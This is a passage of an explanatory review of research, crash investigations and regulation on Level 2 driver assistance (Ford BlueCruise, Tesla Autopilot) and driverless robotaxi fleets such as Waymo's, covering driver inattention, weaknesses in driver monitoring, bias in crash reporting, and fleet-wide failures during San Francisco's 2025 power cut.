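In *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) at the University of Utah found signs that supervising automation takes more effort than driving. They tested 30 drivers, all new to Level 2, on two American motorways, the fairly straight Interstate 15 and the more winding, mountainous Interstate 80. As in Miller's lane-keeping experiment, they used response times to repeated signals to gauge how much attention the drivers had to spare.

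Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving by hand, which suggested extra workload. After six weeks of commuting in a Level 2 car, this extra workload shrank on the easier road but not on the harder one. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity, however, showed no effect of automation on workload or engagement.

The slower responses suggest that something was occupying the drivers, but do not prove that it was the road. Drivers might also respond slowly because they are wondering what the car will do next or trying to understand the dashboard.

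The same project also filmed its drivers during the weeks of commuting. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was demanding. As the weeks passed, they spent more time on activities other than driving, with no sign that the increase was larger when the automation was on. Without the comparison with manual driving, the researchers might have attributed the increase to the automation, when it came from drivers getting used to the car.

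Warnings from the system became more frequent, which the Utah researchers took as a sign that drivers had relaxed their monitoring. Drivers also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while the automation was on, and feeling increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander.

For the US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), 48 people in four groups completed four simulator drives over about two weeks, with cooperative adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance, both or neither. All four groups looked at the road ahead about equally in the first session. By the last, those with the cruise control looked ahead more than those with no assistance and spent less time looking inside the car, perhaps because they no longer had to check their speed.

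Looking ahead did not reliably prevent crashes. In the first and last sessions, drivers encountered either a deer running across the road or a barrel rolling into it, and more than 80% hit the deer or barrel. All 12 drivers with both systems crashed in the first session and eight did in the last, compared with 11 and nine of the 12 drivers with no assistance. The groups were too small to draw much from these differences, but the results gave no sign that practice with the systems had made drivers worse at responding.

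### Why the results differ

The type of system probably explains part of the disagreement. In the transport department's simulator, lane-keeping assistance vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and gently steered the car back if it crossed the line. The driver still had to steer, and so had to keep looking ahead. Pilot Assist steers continuously, which leaves the driver freer to look elsewhere. In the Volvo trial, adaptive cruise control alone also had smaller and less consistent effects than Pilot Assist.

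The studies also measured different things. Response times show how much spare attention a driver has, gaze shows where she is looking, and coded video shows what her hands are doing. A driver could find supervision tiring while a researcher sits beside her, then pick up her phone when she is alone. Both findings would be correct, and the effort of supervising might be one reason she stops.

The type of road also matters. In Utah, practice made supervision easier only on the simpler motorway, and the most distracted Volvo drivers were those who drove the most on motorways. Drivers may relax where the system works well and little happens, and stay alert elsewhere, which would explain both results. They could still miss a rare hazard on an easy road.

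None of this explains why the Utah footage showed no extra distraction with the automation on while the Volvo footage did. The two teams used different cars, drivers and comparisons, and either result could be partly due to when people chose to use the automation. Researchers could remove that problem by disabling the steering assistance on randomly chosen days and comparing the same commuters on the same roads.

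### Effects on crashes

Even distracted drivers could be safer overall if the automation prevents enough crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police records from 17 American states to examine whether cars with Level 2 automation had lower crash rates than similar cars with only automatic emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017.

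| Crashes, with Level 2 compared to crash avoidance alone | Difference in rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end, motorways | −26% | −45% to 0% |
| Nissan, rear-end, slow roads | −43% | −59% to −20% |
| Nissan, lane departure, motorways | −25% | −44% to 0% |
| Nissan, lane departure, slow roads | −31% | −49% to −7% |
| BMW, lane departure, motorways | −11% | −32% to +17% |

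Cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. The differences were at least as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the difference in lane departures on motorways was larger in the dark. Another is that people who paid extra for the system may drive more carefully.

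Differences in where people drive could also distort the results, because Cicchino had each group's total mileage but not its mileage on each type of road. Suppose that owners with Level 2 drive 6,000 of every 10,000 miles on motorways and other owners drive 5,000, with the rest on slow roads. If both groups are equally safe on each type of road, the Level 2 owners will have 20% more motorway crashes per total mile and 20% fewer on slow roads. This difference in driving could hide a benefit of Level 2 on motorways, but it could not explain lower crash rates on both types of road.

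Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Cicchino summarises earlier research by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, on the same Nissans and BMWs. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissans with forward collision warning and automatic braking, and 13% lower for equivalent BMWs. Level 2 did not reduce claims any more than adaptive cruise control did for either make. IIHS points out that the claims do not show what type of road the car was on or whether the system was active, and that many come from low-speed collisions that Level 2 could not affect.

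Owners may also use the systems too little for any effect to show up. Cicchino cites research on General Motors' Super Cruise, which found that drivers never used the system in 28% of equipped vehicles and used it for an average of 40% of miles on eligible roads in the others. If a system halved crashes while it was on but drivers used it for only 10% of motorway miles, total motorway crashes would fall by about 5%. Cicchino's Nissan analysis included 69 motorway lane-departure crashes in cars with Level 2, and chance could move a count that small by about a quarter in either direction, so a 5% rise or fall would be hard to detect.

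Even a perfect motorway automation system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, rear-end collisions and unintentional lane departures on interstate motorways made up 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States. Emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already prevent some of these crashes.

Cicchino concludes that no convincing evidence shows Level 2 prevents crashes. Her data, which cover early systems that Nissan and BMW have since replaced, do not show that it causes them either. In the break-even calculation, a net effect near zero could mean that the automation changes little, or that it handles many hazards but makes drivers worse at handling the rest. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know when the system was on, both during ordinary driving and at the time of each crash.

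## Crash investigations

Crash statistics seldom show whether a Level 2 system was on, where the driver was looking or what the car's sensors had detected, but investigators can sometimes recover all of this for a single crash. Their reports describe drivers who had stopped watching the road in cars that could not brake for the hazard ahead. Alcohol, speed or a badly placed vehicle often added to the danger. The reports cannot show how often such crashes happen, and the US database of them is too uneven to show it either.

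The most detailed reconstructions come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the probable causes of crashes and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil damages cases. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary traffic at motorway speed. The crashes killed three people in total.

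### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 pm, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston in the centre lane of Interstate 10, with his Ford in hands-free mode. The Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The speed limit was 70 mph (113 km/h). Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash.

The road was straight, lit and dry, with little traffic. The Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. Another driver had avoided it shortly before with a quick lane change. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

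A camera on the Ford's steering column tracks the driver's gaze. Twenty-nine seconds before impact, the car warned him to look at the road, and it warned him again eight seconds before impact. In the last five seconds, he alternated between looking at the central screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). He had been following directions on that screen to a charging station.

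The NTSB found that the driver using BlueCruise probably failed to respond because the navigation display distracted him, and that he was distracted because he relied too much on the system. It listed two contributing factors: the car could not detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda was standing in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment.

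### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 am, a Ford in hands-free mode, with a 23-year-old woman at the wheel, hit a stopped Hyundai at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone on Interstate 95 where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane, and the impact pushed the Hyundai into the Prius. The Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Hyundai driver, who was getting out of his car, both died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

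The woman received a distraction alert 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system classified her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her attentive, with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, in her left hand.

The NTSB estimated from a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash that the driver's blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL when it happened. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. The probable cause was her failure to respond because of alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction caused by her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate so far above the speed limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and no trial date had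 been set when Newsday reported on the case.

One of the two drivers had much more time than the other. The last column of the table assumes hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road.

| Case | Distance at which the stopped car came into view | Time in view | Time left to start braking and still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, at 74.7 mph | 396 m | 12 s | 9.8 s |
| Philadelphia, at 71 mph | 160 m | 5 s | 3.0 s |
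| Philadelphia, at the 45 mph limit | 160 m | 7.9 s | 6.7 s |

Almost anyone watching the road in San Antonio would have had time to stop. In Philadelphia, a sober and attentive driver at the same speed would have had at most three seconds, and possibly less, because a third car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles at the last moment. The Ford stored data on the vehicle ahead only for the final two seconds, so investigators could not tell how long the third car had blocked the driver's view.

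### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to slow for traffic. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can misidentify a road sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that sudden, unnecessary braking would endanger the traffic behind. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed them even if it had detected the stopped vehicles. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but does not mention this limitation.

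Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the combined confidence from the camera and radar is high. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to brake for a stationary car at that speed in the dark.

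For the driver, both crashes were silent failures. Someone whose car has slowed behind moving traffic hundreds of times has little reason to suspect that it will respond differently to a stopped car. The San Antonio driver barely looked at the road, unlike the drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments, who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to act.

Better braking could have saved lives even if the drivers had behaved the same way. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard from 146 feet (45 metres) away. According to a study the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

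### What the driver monitoring missed

Ford's system issued an alert when a driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. The San Antonio driver's longest recorded look at the screen in the final five seconds was 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to five. The system rated him attentive throughout, although he spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen.

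Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and keep repeating this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres between glances. A camera can register the eye movement in 0.2 seconds, but a person can rarely work out in that time that the car ahead is stationary, especially on a quiet road where nobody expects it.

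A limit on single glances would not have caught this behaviour either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, advises designers of in-car screens to keep each glance under two seconds, and the driver's last three looks at the screen all met that guideline. Including the long glances that set off the two alerts, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The first of those long glances mostly fell before that period, so the total covers about the last 34 to 37 seconds, but that is still a large part of the approach spent looking away.

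The Philadelphia crash exposed another weakness. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it does not capture an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. In November 2024, investigators seated a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the image from the crash and had him hold a phone in that space and look at it. The system classed his gaze as on the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classed his gaze as off the road.

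The test used one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that the driver could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but not that she did. Investigators never obtained her phone. Its call records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text when it happened, but they would not show app use.

### Alcohol, speed and overreliance

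It is hard to say how much the automation contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Between 2020 and 2023, 30% to 32% of US road deaths involved alcohol impairment, nearly all of them in manually driven cars. A drunk driver can also face the road with open eyes and fail to react, which would produce the same gaze record as looking at a phone in the line of sight.

Data transmitted by the car show that the driver was already speeding, at 77 mph, with her eyes off the road almost two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was available but not active. She switched it on about ten seconds later, and it entered hands-free mode 86 seconds before impact. The automation may have made it easier for her to keep speeding and looking away, because the car held its lane and speed while her forearms rested on the wheel.

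The NTSB inferred the driver's overreliance on automation from the position of the phone and the earlier alert. It did not interview her and could not establish how much she had used the car. It nevertheless states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, but the evidence supports this well only for the San Antonio crash.

The San Antonio case is stronger evidence of overreliance. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and showed no signs of intoxication when police checked him, although nobody took a blood sample. He had ignored the purpose of two alerts within half a minute. However, investigators could not get records for his second phone, and an image from two seconds before impact shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. He could have been blinking, and investigators found no other sign of fatigue.

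Even here, the investigation cannot show what he would have done in an ordinary car, since drivers also look at navigation screens while steering by hand. The Washington simulator experiment and the Volvo field trial make it more plausible that automation lengthened his glances, but their results concern groups of drivers and cannot establish whether it did so in his case.

### Earlier investigations

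The NTSB had warned about drivers relying on automation since 2017, mostly after crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

| Crash | What happened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A Tesla hit an articulated lorry crossing its path | A steering-wheel sensor is a poor measure of attention |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A Tesla hit a stationary fire engine | Stopped vehicles on fast roads are a recurring weakness |
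| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian | A paid safety driver can stop watching too |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A Tesla hit the crash cushion at the end of a barrier | Some drivers misuse the system deliberately |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A Tesla hit another articulated lorry | Much the same crash as Williston could happen nearly three years later |

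Autopilot in the Williston car used force on the steering wheel to judge whether the driver was engaged. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands for 25 seconds in total. The Mountain View driver was playing a game on his phone. According to the NTSB, inattention due to overreliance on automation was among the probable causes of every Level 2 crash it had investigated before the two Ford cases.

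The Tempe crash was different because the car was a prototype and the woman behind the wheel was at work. The sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than five seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. In its 2019 findings, the NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its test drivers or guard against their growing complacency. An employer can rotate staff, watch recordings and put two people in a car, but nobody does this for a private owner.

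After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked manufacturers for a better way to detect driver disengagement and for systems that would work only on suitable roads. Ford, which sold no Level 2 cars at the time, later built a gaze camera and a restriction to mapped motorways into its hands-free BlueCruise system. The 2024 crashes therefore happened in cars with safeguards that the earlier Teslas lacked. A camera detects much more than a steering sensor, but the driver in San Antonio met the system's attention requirements without trying to deceive it.

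### Recent crashes and open investigations

Overreliance and distraction also appear to have been the main causes of an October 2025 crash in China's Jiangxi province involving a car made by Changan. The problem is therefore not limited to American drivers or to Tesla and Ford.

In a 2026 crash in Texas, the driver of a Tesla overrode the system by pressing the accelerator. In the BlueCruise crashes, by contrast, the danger came from a driver who did nothing. Investigators cannot tell from a record of the pedal's position alone whether a driver pressed the accelerator deliberately, mistook it for the brake, or was wrong about which mode was on. These would call for different remedies, and gaze monitoring might have no effect on any of them.

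A separate NHTSA investigation into Tesla concerns late warnings. Newsday reports that the agency began it in 2024 and escalated it in March 2026. The agency was examining nine crashes in which the self-driving software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions because the cameras were not detecting hazards. If NHTSA confirms this, even drivers who respond promptly to every alert would have been at risk.

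The newest case concerns openpilot, the open-source software that supplied many of the takeover recordings in the ADAS-TO collection. comma.ai sells a camera device that runs the software, and owners install the device in cars that may have come with less capable driver assistance or none. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). The cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their lane, including one that belonged to an emergency crew.

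The investigation is open, and NHTSA has not yet established what the system was doing in each crash. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that one aim of the investigation is to obtain data to verify this. The device may only have been recording, so finding it in a wrecked car does not show that it was steering. Responsibility is also harder to trace than in a Ford because one company makes the device, volunteers write some of the software, and another company built the car, its brakes and its radar.

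The number of crashes is a poor measure of openpilot's safety. By Comma's own count, its users have driven more than 402 million miles, which would mean one crash for every 80 million miles. But the five crashes are only those that NHTSA knows about, and it has not confirmed that the system was on in any of them. The true rate could be much higher or lower.

### What a case report can show

Crash investigations are most useful for showing how several failures combine. In Philadelphia, a car broke down in a live lane and another driver stopped to help. A third car may have hidden them both from an approaching driver, who was drunk, speeding and probably looking at a phone. Her car's monitoring system classified her as attentive, its cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at that speed, and its emergency brakes did not engage. The outcome might have been different if any one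 of these factors had been absent. A survey or simulator study would normally isolate one or two of them and miss the combination.

A single case report can also prove that a failure is possible, such as a gaze camera missing a phone at the top of the steering wheel, or a driver spending most of his time looking at a screen without getting an alert. Manufacturers can act on such findings without knowing how common the failures are.

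Crash investigations cannot show how often distraction leads to a crash, because investigators study only the crashes. Suppose 10,000 drivers look at a screen while a Level 2 car approaches a stopped vehicle, and all but ten look up in time. Those ten crash, and investigators record ten distracted drivers. Investigators would record the same thing if only 20 drivers had been distracted and half of them had crashed, even though the chance of a crash is one in 1,000 in the first case and one in two in the second.

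This selection also explains why inattention appears in every Level 2 investigation. When the automation fails to brake for a visible hazard, an attentive driver usually brakes instead, so there is no crash to investigate. Investigators would therefore expect to find an inattentive driver in every case even if most Level 2 drivers paid close attention. The reports also omit the crashes that the automation prevented.

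### Why crash counts by manufacturer cannot be compared

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. The crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and most other manufacturers had reported fewer than 32 each.

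These figures partly reflect how well each company finds out about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports began that way. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. At most two of Ford's 35 reports began with data from the car.

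By a rough estimate from the NTSB's percentages, excluding the crashes that companies discovered through transmitted data would leave Tesla with about 415 reports and all other manufacturers together with about 325, reducing Tesla's share from 85% to 56%. This adjustment goes too far, since owners or police would eventually have told Tesla about some of the crashes it first learned about through transmitted data. It still shows that a large part of the gap could come from differences in how companies detect crashes.

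Low numbers from other companies are also suspicious given how many of their cars have the technology. Nine manufacturers make up 80% of the US passenger fleet, and 54% of their 2023 models had lane centring, which in practice means they were capable of Level 2. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes.

Even a complete count of crashes could be misleading without the distance driven with the system on, which manufacturers do not have to report.

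| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with Level 2 on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 200 | 60 |
| Share the company learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Crashes reported | 180 | 6 |
| True crashes per 100 million miles | 20 | 60 |

Manufacturer A reports 30 times as many crashes as manufacturer B, but manufacturer B's cars crash three times as often per mile. Road type would distort the comparison further, because a system that works only on motorways avoids the junctions where many crashes happen.

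Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed numerous reports several months after the crashes instead of within five days, according to AP's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. A count taken before those reports arrived would have been too low for Tesla, even though it detects more crashes than any other company.

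Under the 30-second rule, a crash counts whether the automation caused it, failed to prevent it or had already handed control to the driver. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of what the car and driver were doing, but US rules do not require cars to keep one for Level 2 systems. The data recorder covered by regulations stores speed and braking but does not have to record whether the automation was on. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored BlueCruise data and images of the road saved nothing from the crash. In both BlueCruise crashes, investigators needed Ford's help, and a tool that is not on sale, to read the data the cars had kept. Without these, neither they nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

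## Dependence on driverless fleets

A Level 4 robotaxi never hands control to its passenger, so an inattentive passenger cannot cause a crash like those involving BlueCruise. The robotaxi company Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But the cars in a fleet share software, communications and remote staff, so one problem can affect many of them at once. Such problems have already blocked streets and delayed emergency crews. A city might also become unable to manage without its robotaxis, but this is still a forecast.

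### What replaces the driver

A driverless car relies on its software and sensors, on maps that go out of date when a road crew closes a ramp, and on a mobile network that connects it to remote staff. A remote adviser can answer a question or suggest a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. A remote driver can steer, brake or accelerate the car over the network.

Aurora lets people advise its driverless lorries but not control them. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that if nobody answers a lorry's request, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

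Waymo's cars also rely on advice from staff, who respond when a car sends a request but do not watch the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo also had a tool that let a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), but it had never used the tool outside training.

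Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. In a reply published with Interiano's, the company said its staff can take control only when a robotaxi is stopped or almost stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

The speed limit matters because the remote operator sees the road after a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures. In 300 milliseconds a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. Delay is less dangerous when the operator only advises the car, because the car keeps checking its surroundings.

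Wrong advice from remote workers can still do harm. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, although all seven companies told the office that their cars would reject dangerous suggestions. None would disclose how often staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily the fleets depend on remote workers.

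This dependence may also affect a car's automation level. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car awaiting advice belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 arguably the better label. On this view, the car still hands over to a human, who now sits in an office instead of the driver's seat.

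### One fault, many cars

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of stopping in the road. On average, one car stops each hour, and a tow truck can deal with it. A shared fault, such as a bad software update, might also have a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of stopping all the cars at once. This would add only 0.1 stops per hour to the average.

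| | Independent stops only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops per hour | 1 | 1.1 |
| How often ten or more cars stop in the same hour | About once in 1,000 years | About once in 14 months |
| Cars stopped in the worst likely event | A handful | 1,000 |

The average does not show the difference between the two cities. A year of monitoring might not show it either, since there is a 42% chance that the shared fault would not occur in that time. A small trial would also reveal little about the consequences, because 20 stationary cars cause much less disruption than 1,000.

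Many driverless cars can stop even when none has a fault, because an outside event can make them all need help at the same moment, as a power cut did in San Francisco.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its fleet in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began failing around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo started recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose far above usual, and some cars waited for an answer at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

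Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, a precaution from the company's early deployment, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can immobilise a fleet of 800 cars. Twenty advisers each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Each car normally sends a request after every 40 minutes of driving, which makes about 20 a minute. In a blackout, each sends one after every ten minutes of driving. The queue grows until half the fleet is stationary, and each car waits about ten minutes for an answer. Either doubling the staff or halving the requests would remove nearly all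 the delay.

Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, or about two stops per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

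Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and the dark signals would have caused jams even without robotaxis. Waymo normally keeps its stoppage figures confidential, so outsiders cannot compare that day with an ordinary one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The effect on emergency services is clearer. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

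Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" by the company, not a software failure in the cars. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

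Waymo has since added a way to mark a blackout area for the whole fleet. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo director says that cars in such an area no longer need to contact staff at dark signals. This deals with the cause of the December backlog, but a mobile network failure would be a different problem. Waymo says its cars can drive on without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. After an earthquake, hundreds might have to do so at once on damaged or crowded streets. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking roads in a disaster, but this has not yet happened.

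### Shared mistakes and fleet-wide withdrawals

Cars in a driverless fleet can also repeat the same driving error because they share software. If a Waymo car enters a closed work zone because its software failed to recognise the closure, every car running that software may have the same weakness, whereas a human driver who makes this mistake does not make other drivers more likely to repeat it.

Waymo began driverless motorway driving in California in November 2025 and paused it in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed motorway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that motorway driving resumed in July.

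The changes did not fully solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

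Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on motorways in all five of its motorway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the Californian order did not apply. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The cars kept working on city streets. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman expected the main commercial effect to be on airport trips.

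Waymo has withdrawn or recalled cars for other shared weaknesses. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025, after some passed school buses with their stop arms out, and a pause in Georgia and Texas in May 2026, after some entered flooded streets. An advantage of a common fleet is that a successful correction can reach every car, whereas teaching one human driver about floods doesn't help the others.

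### Emergency crews and California's response

Driverless cars from more than one company had interfered with emergency crews before the power cut. In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco told state regulators in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that this interference was increasing. Its evidence covered Waymo and Cruise, another robotaxi company. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED.

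On 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless cars after documenting cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to focus on fixing the problem. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the target, although Morrison named no company. He also gave no count of incidents or miles driven, so his letter shows a pattern but not whether robotaxis obstruct crews more often than human drivers do.

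California already requires companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to direct cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes its main requirements, which take effect in July 2028:

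- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.
- They must send local technicians when a car is immobilised or obstructs traffic.
- In a fleet-wide failure, they must immediately tell local governments where their cars are and what condition they are in.
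- A city or county can seek up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes.

The capacity rule addresses surges like San Francisco's, but connections alone would not have cleared the backlog there, because the cars were waiting for people to answer. The penalties for a similar event could also be small. If all three cars that SFCTA says hindered emergency crews had exceeded the 30-minute limit, the maximum penalty would have been $30,000.

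The licence rule, as Legal 500 describes it, covers remote drivers. It may not apply to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who give advice rather than drive. Companies must also file quarterly reports on their technicians' response times and their handling of fleet-wide failures, and the state will publish summaries. Those summaries could include some of the figures that Waymo has withheld.

The Reason Foundation, a think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) to an earlier version of the bill because it prescribed methods instead of setting performance standards. A performance standard might limit how long a car may block a road and let the company choose between more technicians and better software. Such a standard would be harder to enforce for rare events, since regulators would learn only in an emergency whether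 the company had chosen well.

### Why fewer crashes can accompany larger failures

Waymo's analysis of its driving through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter also reports a claimed 95% reduction in serious crashes. By August the fleet had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

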